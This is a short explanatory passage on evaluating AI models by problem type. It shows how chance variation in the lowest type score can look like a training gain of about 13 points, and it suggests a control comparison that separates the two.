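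Developers who use type scores this way have to allow for chance. If a model is equally good at five types of problem and scores 60% overall, its lowest type score on a test with 20 problems per type will average about 47%. On new problems of that type, it will score about 60%. A developer who trained the model on that type between the two tests would see a gain of about 13 points even if the training did nothing. To measure the effect of the training, the developer could train a second copy of the model on another type and test both copies on the same new problems.
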